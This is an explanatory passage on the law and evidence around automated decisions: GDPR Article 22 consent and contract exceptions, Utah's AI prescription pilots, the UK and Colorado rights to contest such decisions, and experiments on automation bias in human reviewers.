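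> A computer program will decide on your loan without an employee reading your application first. The program uses your income over the past 12 months, your debts and any missed payments. Irregular income counts against you, even if your yearly income is steady. The program refuses about 3 in 10 applicants. If it refuses you, you can explain your situation and ask an employee to decide again. If you would rather have an employee decide from the start, you can choose the second button. The loan costs the same, and you will get an answer within two working days.

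The sentence about irregular income is the most useful, because Marta can recognise herself in it and choose the employee, who will look at her tax returns. If enough applicants like her do this, asking for consent will send some of the cases that the model handles badly to a person. A candid lender that had tested its model well enough to know would add that about one refusal in ten is wrong. It is unclear whether the GDPR requires lenders to disclose error rates, but an applicant choosing between a machine and a person would certainly want them.

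The second button must lead to a real decision by a person. If that person simply follows the model's score, the decision still counts as automated under the SCHUFA ruling. The manual route should offer the same loan on the same terms. A two-day wait is a natural result of using people, but a six-week wait would look like a penalty for refusing automation.

If Marta chooses the machine, the lender asks her to confirm. The Board suggests two steps for explicit consent, so she could tick a box beside the words "I agree that a computer program alone decides on my loan" and then enter a code from a text message. This guards against a stray click and gives the lender better evidence that she was the one who agreed.

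The lender then records the time, her choice and the exact version of the text she saw. Under Article 7, the lender must be able to prove that she consented, and a database entry reading "consent: yes" would not prove what she agreed to.

Finally, Marta needs a visible way to withdraw her consent. Withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing was, so the lender should put a link in her account and in every message about the application. Beside the link, the lender should explain what withdrawing would change at that point, which depends on whether the model has already decided.

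The four employees who handle reviews also make the manual decisions, and they have 28 working hours a day between them. Suppose that a careful decision takes 15 minutes and that 2% of the 2,000 applicants choose a person. Those 40 decisions take 10 hours, which leaves 36 minutes for each of the 30 reviews on request. If 5% choose a person, the 100 decisions take 25 hours, which leaves only 6 minutes for each review. The lender then has to hire more people or make the second button less attractive. It has a financial reason to make the button less attractive, but the GDPR forbids doing so.

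### Why lenders prefer the contract exception

Because obtaining explicit consent takes this work, a lender will usually try to rely on the contract exception instead. It then doesn't need a second button or a confirmation code, and the applicant has no consent to withdraw. The lender also avoids the risk that a court later finds the consent invalid, which would leave thousands of past refusals without a legal basis.

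An organisation can rely on the contract exception only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. European regulators read the word narrowly in their 2018 guidelines, which require the organisation to show that it could not achieve the same goal with an effective method that intrudes less on privacy. The regulators accept that the number of cases can make human decisions impractical. In their example, an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may use software to draw up a shortlist. In the Meta Platforms case of 2023 (C-252/21), the Court of Justice also read "necessary" strictly, as objectively indispensable to the contract. That case concerned Article 6, but lawyers who favour a strict reading can argue that the word should mean the same in Article 22.

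Marta's lender could use the argument from numbers. Spending 15 minutes on each of its 2,000 daily applications would take 500 hours a day, the work of about 72 employees, and the lender has four. A critic would reply that the lender chose to employ four, and that a company should not be able to create a necessity by not hiring. The commentary's more generous reading avoids this dispute, because the only question is whether the lender needs to decide about creditworthiness at all.

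On the strict reading of "necessary", the two exceptions also conflict. A lender that offers a manual alternative so that consent is freely given shows that it can decide without automation, which makes it harder to claim that automation is indispensable. It should therefore choose its exception at the start. The Board's consent guidelines do not allow an organisation to ask for consent and then switch to another legal ground if problems arise with that consent. The generous reading of "necessary" in the Council's draft recital would remove most of this difficulty.

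Consent still matters for sensitive data, where the contract exception is not enough. The Court of Justice has interpreted this category broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case (C-184/20), it held that the category includes data from which someone can infer a sensitive fact, such as a spouse's name that reveals sexual orientation. In the 2024 Lindenapotheke case (C-21/23), it treated customers' online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though the medicines needed no prescription. A private company that wants software to decide about medical treatment in Europe will therefore find it hard to avoid asking for the patient's consent.

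### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has tried something close to this. The state has no equivalent of Article 22, but its law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so a patient's agreement alone could not make an AI prescription lawful. Utah's "regulatory sandbox" lets officials temporarily suspend such rules for a company. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used it to let an AI system renew prescriptions.

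The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which the state and Doctronic signed in October 2025. Before the system discusses a renewal, Doctronic must give the patient its name and contact details, disclose that she is dealing with generative AI, explain precisely how it will use and share her data, and tell her that she can complain to the state. She must acknowledge these disclosures before continuing. Under the company's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, she also consents to take part and may ask for a human physician at any point.

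The listed disclosures include less than a European patient could expect about how the system decides and how a mistake could affect her. But a Doctronic patient has better access to a human, because she can leave the automated process halfway through, whereas Article 22 guarantees human intervention once a machine has decided.

The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start or change a treatment. The patient verifies her identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in her health. It then either sends the renewal to her pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. National Law Review counts 192 permitted drugs. They include common treatments for asthma, diabetes and high blood pressure, but also antidepressants and the blood thinners apixaban and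 rivaroxaban. The agreement excludes controlled substances, such as strong opioids.

Patients who choose an automated renewal are also choosing a lower price. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for an ordinary video visit with a physician. According to Medical Economics (2026), the company offers a free video visit if the AI doesn't clear a request. The company said the $4 covers identity checks and medical records, although its proposal to the state had promised that patients would pay nothing for verification.

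Under the agreement, physicians withdraw in stages. They approve renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, check those for the next 1,000 afterwards, and then review 5 to 10% each month. Later accounts, including Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), apply these numbers to each group of medicines separately. The drug list has at least nine such groups, so under that reading physicians would have to approve about 2,250 decisions before the system could work alone across the whole list.

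The pilot has not come close to that scale. It received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to figures obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and published in October by the radio station KUER. Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that physicians were still reviewing every order in July, although patients had agreed to automated renewals. The state has therefore learned more from the pilot about whether people will sign up than about what happens when nobody checks the order first.

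According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. High agreement is easy to reach when most requests are routine. If physicians would renew 95 of every 100 prescriptions, a program that renewed everything would agree with them 95% of the time but miss every patient who needed a doctor. Slides from the State of Utah are somewhat more informative. Reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, the system tended to be overcautious, and disagreements generally involved mild risks. The state nevertheless removed one drug from the list and commissioned an outside evaluation.

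Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for a halt in April. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment "for months or years". The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still approving every renewal, but that answered the concern only for the first stage.

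The board's objection is a serious challenge to the case for consent. Marta knows why her income is irregular, and a good form can prompt her to ask for human review. But a patient may not know that her kidneys have stopped tolerating her tablets, so she can't tell that she should ask for a physician. Doctronic's agreement partly addresses this problem by limiting how many times a patient can renew before she sees a clinician. The Utah Department of Commerce has set similar limits for Legion Health's pilot, which covers psychiatric medicines. The pilot excludes certain drugs, gives patients a human review whenever they ask, and has a physician check the first 250 requests.

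Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because its AI issues initial prescriptions. It treats only adults with non-severe acne, and only with topical treatments such as creams. The system chooses from a set of approved treatments using photographs of the face and answers to medical questions. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the price starts at $4.99 a month.

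In the Utah pilot, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician checks each day's decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The company says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The pilot runs until October 2027 and has not yet produced results. Even a good result would be little evidence about the drugs on Doctronic's list, because a wrong acne cream does less harm than a wrong blood thinner.

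The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from selling patients' data and from using its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm. The liability rule makes consent easier to defend, because patients who agree to be treated by a machine can still seek compensation if it harms them. Federal law remains a problem, because neither the patient nor the state can waive it. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO's report whether the system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

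Utah is now drafting permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft of 24 November that defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output before it reaches the patient. Later checks and sample checks would not count, so Nolla's second and third stages would still be fully automated under the draft. Fully automated systems could operate only under an agreement with the state, even if the patient consented. Whoever controls such a system would be liable for malpractice as a health care provider, and a hospital could not make anyone's coverage or employment depend on using it.

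## The case for permitting automation and guaranteeing a challenge afterwards

Article 22 and Utah's draft rules each set a condition that an organisation must meet before a machine may decide alone. Supporters of a third arrangement would drop such conditions for most decisions and instead require the organisation to tell people about the decision, explain it and let them bring a challenge to a human. The United Kingdom adopted this model in February 2026, and Colorado will apply a version of it from January 2027.

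### Why neither route should be the entry condition

Supporters of this view argue that prior review and consent both tend to become formalities. They say that a reviewer with 50 seconds for each file will approve whatever the model recommends, and that an applicant who needs a loan will agree to anything required to finish the form. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has found some support for the first claim. Between March 2025 and January 2026, it spoke to more than 30 employers about their recruitment software. Many said that the software only supported human decisions, but according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the ICO's evidence suggested that often no human was meaningfully involved. The employers took part voluntarily, so human involvement may well be weaker at others.

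On this view, the effort should go into notice, testing, explanation and appeal. Suppose Marta's lender does not ask for consent. One of its four employees tests the model, and the other three handle requests for review. At 15 minutes a file, the tester can decide 28 randomly chosen refusals a day from scratch. One refusal in ten is wrong, so in 20 working days the tester will find about 56 errors in 560 files. If many of them concern self-employed people with irregular income, the lender can see the pattern and correct the model. The next translator who applies then gets her loan without having to request a review. The other three employees still have 42 minutes for each of the 30 daily requests.

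The tester could also check approvals, which the other kinds of review miss, but this is slow because only one approval in 35 is wrong.

A lender that uses prior review or consent can also test its model. The disagreement is over which of these the law should require when staff time is limited.

### Huq's argument against a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, goes further and denies that people have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four possible justifications for such a right and concludes that none of them supports it: humans might make fewer errors across the whole population; people have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and in giving and hearing reasons; a machine might fail to treat someone as an individual or to reason about the case; and automation might harm society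 more widely, for example by shifting power.

The first justification depends on facts that vary from case to case. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgment and found far fewer of them.

Huq also doubts that human and machine decisions differ as sharply as a right to a human decision implies. People choose what a model predicts and which data it learns from, so he thinks the real dispute is about when humans take part. That describes fairly how models are made, but it doesn't help Marta much, because the people who designed her lender's model never considered her file.

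He would limit machine decisions in other ways. He argues that a machine should not decide when there is no measurable outcome worth predicting, so an employer without a good measure of job performance should not have software evaluate its staff. A machine also should not make ethical or morally charged judgments. In other cases, people should have an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would also include due process, privacy and equality.

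A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so about 20 in 100 applicants given a 20% risk of default should default. But calibration is measured across groups. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated for people with gaps in their income, Marta could be wrongly refused the loan because its data did not include the tax returns that set her apart.

Huq's argument covers only decisions by the state, which he chose partly because they can deprive people of their liberty or basic income. That arguably makes them the strongest case for a right to a human decision. If the argument for that right fails there, it looks even weaker against a private lender, although a private lender is not bound by the other duties that public bodies have.

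Others have reached similar conclusions. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises Huq's position as a demand for better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), the legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl tests this right against aims ranging from accuracy to dignity, concludes that it "has failed on all counts", and proposes other legal mechanisms to strengthen people's agency.

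Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that comparing automation with flawed humans misses how complex decisions about people are, since they involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly agrees, because he excludes morally charged judgments from automation. Which judgments count as morally charged remains in dispute. Most people would probably include taking a child into care and leave out setting a credit limit, but dismissing a worker is much harder to classify.

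### A right to contest

If the law doesn't require a human to make the decision, the right to challenge it afterwards matters much more. Kaminski and Urban (2021) provide the fullest theory of such a right in *The Right to Contest AI*. They observe that American proposals for regulating AI concentrate on system-wide measures, such as audits and impact assessments. They want individuals to have a right to contest decisions as well, modelled on due process, the principle that someone facing a serious decision should have notice and a fair hearing.

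They sort such rights along two axes: from precise rules to general standards, and from rights that mostly guarantee a procedure to rights that also settle what the person is entitled to. Combining the axes gives four types, which they illustrate with existing schemes.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a general procedural right to contest an automated decision, but it sets out no steps for doing so and no test for who should win. The US Fair Credit Billing Act is far more precise. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge on a credit card bill, and the Act lists what counts as a billing error. The card company must settle the matter within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, and may not collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

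A standard suits many kinds of decision, but it lets the organisation design the process, and organisations often prefer fewer challenges. Precise rules are easier to enforce. They work well for card bills because the errors are few and familiar, such as a wrong amount or a charge for goods that never arrived. It would be harder to list in advance every way a credit model can be wrong about someone.

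Individual challenges and system-wide testing also support each other. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which discusses government systems, points out that one person's challenge can reveal errors affecting many others. If Marta wins her review, a sensible lender would check how many other translators it has refused.

### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that they took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The ICO describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

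Article 22A, introduced by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament has written into statute a test that European regulators developed in guidance. The article's test for a significant decision matches the GDPR's.

An organisation may now automate most of these decisions without a contract, a statute or the person's consent. It still needs an Article 6 ground for using the data, but it can often rely on its own legitimate interests, unless the interests of the people affected outweigh them. The Act also created a list of pre-approved public purposes, called "recognised" legitimate interests, but an organisation cannot base an automated decision on them.

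In return, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The last three safeguards closely follow the GDPR, while the duty to give information goes further than the GDPR's own list of safeguards. All four apply whatever legal ground the organisation relies on. Unlike in the EU, that includes decisions authorised by statute.

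In draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO interprets these provisions to mean that people must receive information about the actual outcome and "the specific aspects of their case that influenced it", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A general privacy notice is not enough. In the UK, Marta's lender would therefore have to tell her that the gaps in her income counted against her. She could then send her tax returns and ask an employee to look at them.

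As the law firm Hogan Lovells explains, the draft distinguishes human "involvement" while the decision is being made from human "intervention" afterwards. A decision with human involvement falls outside the new articles, which include intervention among their safeguards. Human input counts as involvement only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision to the person affected, so occasional spot checks do not qualify. Designing the system does not qualify either, because the designer cannot influence a particular outcome. The ICO therefore rejects, for legal purposes, Huq's view that designing a model is continuous with deciding a case.

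Whether a decision is significant can depend on the person. A frozen bank account may be a nuisance to one customer and leave another unable to buy food. The draft encourages an organisation to give everyone the safeguards unless it is confident it can tell such customers apart.

Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. An automated decision may use such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A British lender whose model uses bank statements would have to exclude payments to clinics and churches or go back to asking applicants for consent.

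Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect. Parliament must approve each regulation, and ministers cannot use the power to amend the four safeguards. Critics of the bill objected that a minister could still redefine its central concepts without a new Act.

A weakness of the UK model is that its safeguards cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An employer that wrongly believes its recruiters are making the decisions will therefore not offer the safeguards, and the ICO's recruitment findings suggest that this mistake is common. But an organisation has less to gain from a nominal reviewer in the UK, where it would only save the cost of the safeguards, than in the EU, where it might appear to avoid a prohibition.

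The details are still unsettled. Consultation on the ICO's draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) closed on 29 May, and the draft will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases, which gives it more weight than ordinary guidance. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that the regulator was still collecting evidence on AI agents for the code in October. A new Information Commission has meanwhile replaced the ICO, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026).

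### What the European Commission proposed

The Commission's rewrite of Article 22, in the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, was much more modest than the British reform. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) sets out its wording, which would have allowed a significant decision to rest solely on automated processing "only where" it was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation would still have needed one of these three existing exceptions, and the safeguards in paragraph 3 would not have changed.

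Paragraph 1 would no longer have opened with a person's right, and the contract exception would have applied even where a human could have made the decision.

The Commission argued that the new wording would increase legal certainty. It had a good case on one point, because "only where" would have ended the old dispute about whether people must exercise their right before it protects them. The Commission also wanted to reduce costs for business. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), it presented the whole package as saving €5 billion by 2029.

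Opponents such as EDRi wanted the article to remain a prohibition. Replacing a right with a list of permitted cases would make automation look like the default. A person can also invoke a right in her own name. The change to the contract exception would have had more practical effect, because lenders could have stopped asking for consent.

The governments took the rewrite out of the Council's text in early 2026. They kept the point about contracts, but the June draft puts it in a recital. A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it, so a court that reads "necessary" strictly would still have some room to disagree. Business groups are unhappy with the Council's changes to the package in general. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, calls them a step in completely the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*.

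The Council will next enter "trilogue", the talks in which it, Parliament and the Commission agree on a final text, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy. Parliament could therefore still restore the Commission's wording.

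### Colorado's duties after an adverse outcome

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that the new law would apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delayed it.

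The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision about matters such as work, housing, credit, insurance or health care, whether or not the tool decided alone. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. A lender therefore cannot escape the law by having an employee sign each refusal. Marta keeps her rights even if the employee studies her file for twenty minutes, as long as the score affected the result. This answers the complaint that people can lose their safeguards through a hurried signature, and nobody has to measure how hurried the signature was.

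Before using such a tool, the organisation must give notice, which can be a prominent public notice or link. Most of its duties begin only if the outcome is adverse, such as a refusal or much worse terms. It then has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain the person's rights and how to find out more about the tool and the data.

The person has a right to ask how to correct inaccurate data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Marta's data was accurate, so correction would not help her. She needs the right to "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output. Tax returns should count as primary evidence if she supplies them.

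However, the organisation owes her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender could argue that it can reasonably carry out 30 reviews a day but not 300. The attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027, and the strength of the right to review will depend largely on how those rules treat that phrase.

The law may not cover some of the people who most need a way to challenge automated decisions. It covers work only where an employment relationship exists or may exist, so it probably excludes most ride-hailing drivers. It also excludes activities related to fraud prevention technology, and suspected fraud was one of Uber's two grounds for suspending drivers.

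Enforcement is limited too. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

The law also leaves out part of what supporters of this model recommend. Developers must document a tool's known limitations and tell organisations how to monitor it, but organisations don't have to test how often the tool is wrong. A pattern of errors may therefore come to light only if enough people complain.

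### Finding out, objecting and waiting

The main objection to this model is that it leaves the person affected to put the error right. She has to find out that a machine was involved, understand what went wrong, object, and then wait while the decision stands. Each step will lose some people, and those with the least time, money or confidence will probably drop out first. (How often people use such rights is a question for a later section.)

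The delay before a review can be long. If a Colorado employer dismisses someone on 1 March based on a software score, it can wait until 31 March to explain the decision. The employee then has to ask for a review, and the statute sets no deadline for it. She may have missed two rent payments before anyone looks at her case.

Supporters reply that the law can make each step easier. It can require organisations to send the explanation with the decision, so that nobody has to discover the machine's role. Testing can protect people who never object. Groups could also challenge a system on behalf of those it affects, since a union or a tenants' association might notice a pattern that no single member could see. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for several variations on such a group right.

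But better notices can also lead more people to ask for a review, which leaves less time for each case. If half of the 600 applicants the lender refuses each day asked for one, its three reviewers would have about 4 minutes per case. The 42 minutes in the earlier example depend on 570 people accepting their refusal. Most of them should, because 540 of the refusals are right, but the lender cannot ensure that the 60 people it wrongly refused are the ones who ask for a review.

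To address the problem of waiting for a review, supporters can point to the Fair Credit Billing Act, which lets a customer keep her money until the card company has dealt with the dispute. A law could similarly suspend an automated dismissal or account closure as soon as the person objects. Neither the UK Act nor Colorado's law does this. Suspension would not help Marta, who has no loan to preserve while she waits, but it would help a driver if software closed their account on a Friday evening. Once the driver objected, the platform would have to keep the account open until an employee had examined the case. This would be very close to prior review for every driver who objected in time.

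## Whether human reviewers change the outcome

Prior review, consent with a later appeal, and open automation with a right to challenge can all end with an employee reviewing a machine's output. Prior review depends on that employee the most, because Article 22 then gives the applicant no right to a second review. If reviewers seldom change a wrong result, the lender pays four salaries and Marta still gets the machine's refusal, issued in an employee's name.

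### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows it to be wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when Marta's reviewer confirms her refusal even though her tax returns are in the file. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A reviewer could easily miss the lender's 40 bad approvals this way, since an approval gives little reason to look further.

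The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people trust their own judgment over automated advice, sometimes despite evidence that the advice is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. According to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), false alarms often lead people to stop relying on a system.

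If a lender warns its reviewers that the model makes mistakes, so that they accept fewer wrong refusals, they will probably also overturn some correct ones.

### How many errors four reviewers remove

Suppose a lender's four reviewers spend a combined 28 hours a day checking 2,000 automated decisions, or about 50 seconds on each. If 100 of the decisions are wrong, and the reviewers correct 20 of those but overturn only 1% of the 1,900 correct ones, they remove 20 errors and add 19. The day's review reduces the number of errors from 100 to 99.

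The 1% matters so much because the model is right 19 times as often as it is wrong. Review therefore reduces errors only if the share of wrong results that reviewers catch is more than 19 times the share of correct results that they overturn. This threshold rises as models improve. If the model were wrong in only 20 cases out of 2,000, the share of wrong results caught would have to be more than 99 times the share of correct results overturned.

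The lender can make human review more likely to reduce errors by having people review only the 600 refusals. Of these, 540 are right and 60 are wrong, so the ratio of right to wrong decisions falls to nine, and reviewers can spend 2 minutes and 48 seconds on each file. If they catch 20 of the wrong refusals and overturn 1% of the right ones, they add about 5 errors, and total errors fall from 100 to about 85.

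Counting errors this way gives them all equal weight. A supporter of prior review could reply that a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongly approved loan, although a borrower who can't repay suffers too. But even someone who gives wrongful refusals more weight needs to know how many of them reviewers catch. The 20% and 1% are assumptions, but experiments give some idea of the real rates.

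### What reviewers do with wrong advice

In one recent experiment, reviewers worked at almost exactly the lender's pace. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions, which an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in them. After the first three tables, participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each.

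They caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to understand the rules of the task to see. Marta's refusal is an error of this harder kind. Every number in her file is correct, and the mistake is to treat the gaps between her payments as a sign that she won't repay.

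The participants also rejected some correct figures. On one table, the suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction, and only 21% judged it correctly. If a lender's reviewers often made that kind of mistake, they would add more errors than they corrected.

Experts are misled by wrong AI suggestions less often than lay people, but it still happens often. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on questions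 about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online recruits about 76%.

Pathologists resisted bad advice more successfully in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate to the AI's side of a medical threshold. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments.

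Training may help too. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify military targets in a hypothetical task. After answering, each cadet received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change the answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. West Point teaches its students about AI, but the researchers could not establish that this caused the difference, and fewer than half of the cadets they invited completed the survey.

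In hiring, human reviewers may also follow biased recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. The researchers had matched the main candidates' qualifications and varied their apparent race. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants chose that group up to 90% of the time. Previous hiring experience made no difference.

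Because the candidates were equally qualified, this result looks somewhat worse than it is. Participants who followed the AI did not end up with weaker candidates, whereas a real recruiter might notice that a strong candidate had a low score. Still, people who would have chosen evenly on their own reproduced most of the tool's bias, which human involvement is supposed to prevent.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

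The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested professionals on hiring and lending. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as job and loan applicants. The applicants did timed addition, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The team trained models to predict these results from the applicants' personal characteristics.

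Then, in the summer of 2023, a group of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. One group worked without AI. Another received grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third received grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

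The professionals gave both models equally little weight. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

But the grades still affected who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Reviewers can therefore pass on some of a model's bias even when they ignore most of its useful advice.

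In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a model. They thought they were good at judging an applicant's particular situation, but the experiment didn't test this, because the researchers had limited the models to the same facts the professionals saw. A banker in the study could not have found the equivalent of Marta's tax returns. The result is therefore strong evidence that reviewers don't reliably filter out bias, but weaker evidence about reviewers who know something the model doesn't.

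### Workload, incentives and blame

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. An employer largely controls these factors.

Small differences in effort can change what reviewers do. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This made those participants more likely to accept the AI's figures, whether right or wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse, and by one measure slightly better (68% against 66%). A lender that asks for written reasons only when a reviewer overturns a refusal should expect reviewers to overturn fewer refusals, which will leave more applicants wrongly refused.

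The effect of time pressure is not entirely clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists under time pressure gave in to wrong advice about as often as they did without it, but their estimates were less accurate.

A reliable model can also make reviewers less alert. In a 2016 review of the research, Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The lender's model is right 95% of the time, so a reviewer who agrees with it is usually right and may stop looking for the cases it gets wrong.

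In the Beck experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, but it was only 75 pence and most people could not expect to win it. Attitudes mattered more. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures.

Fear of blame can make reviewers follow an AI's advice more often or less often. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) had 220 people classify blurred photographs. They answered first, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. He told half of them that he would compare their use of the AI with other people's in a short video call afterwards. Their pay did not depend on the comparison, but they used the AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less often than the other half, seemingly because they worried about looking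 lazy, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

In other workplaces, following the machine is safer for the reviewer. Almog cites a study by Albright suggesting that judges can use an algorithm's recommendation to deflect blame when a decision turns out badly. Marta's reviewer has a similar reason to confirm her refusal. If the reviewer overturns it and she defaults, the lender will see the loss and know who approved the loan, but nobody will find out if the reviewer refuses a loan she would have repaid. The lender can correct this imbalance only if it also checks a sample of the refusals its reviewers confirmed.

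### How often officials overrode the system

The best-known override rate comes from Poland, where employment offices began using a computerised questionnaire in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Officials could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The reasons included fear of punishment and lack of time. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government later abolished it.

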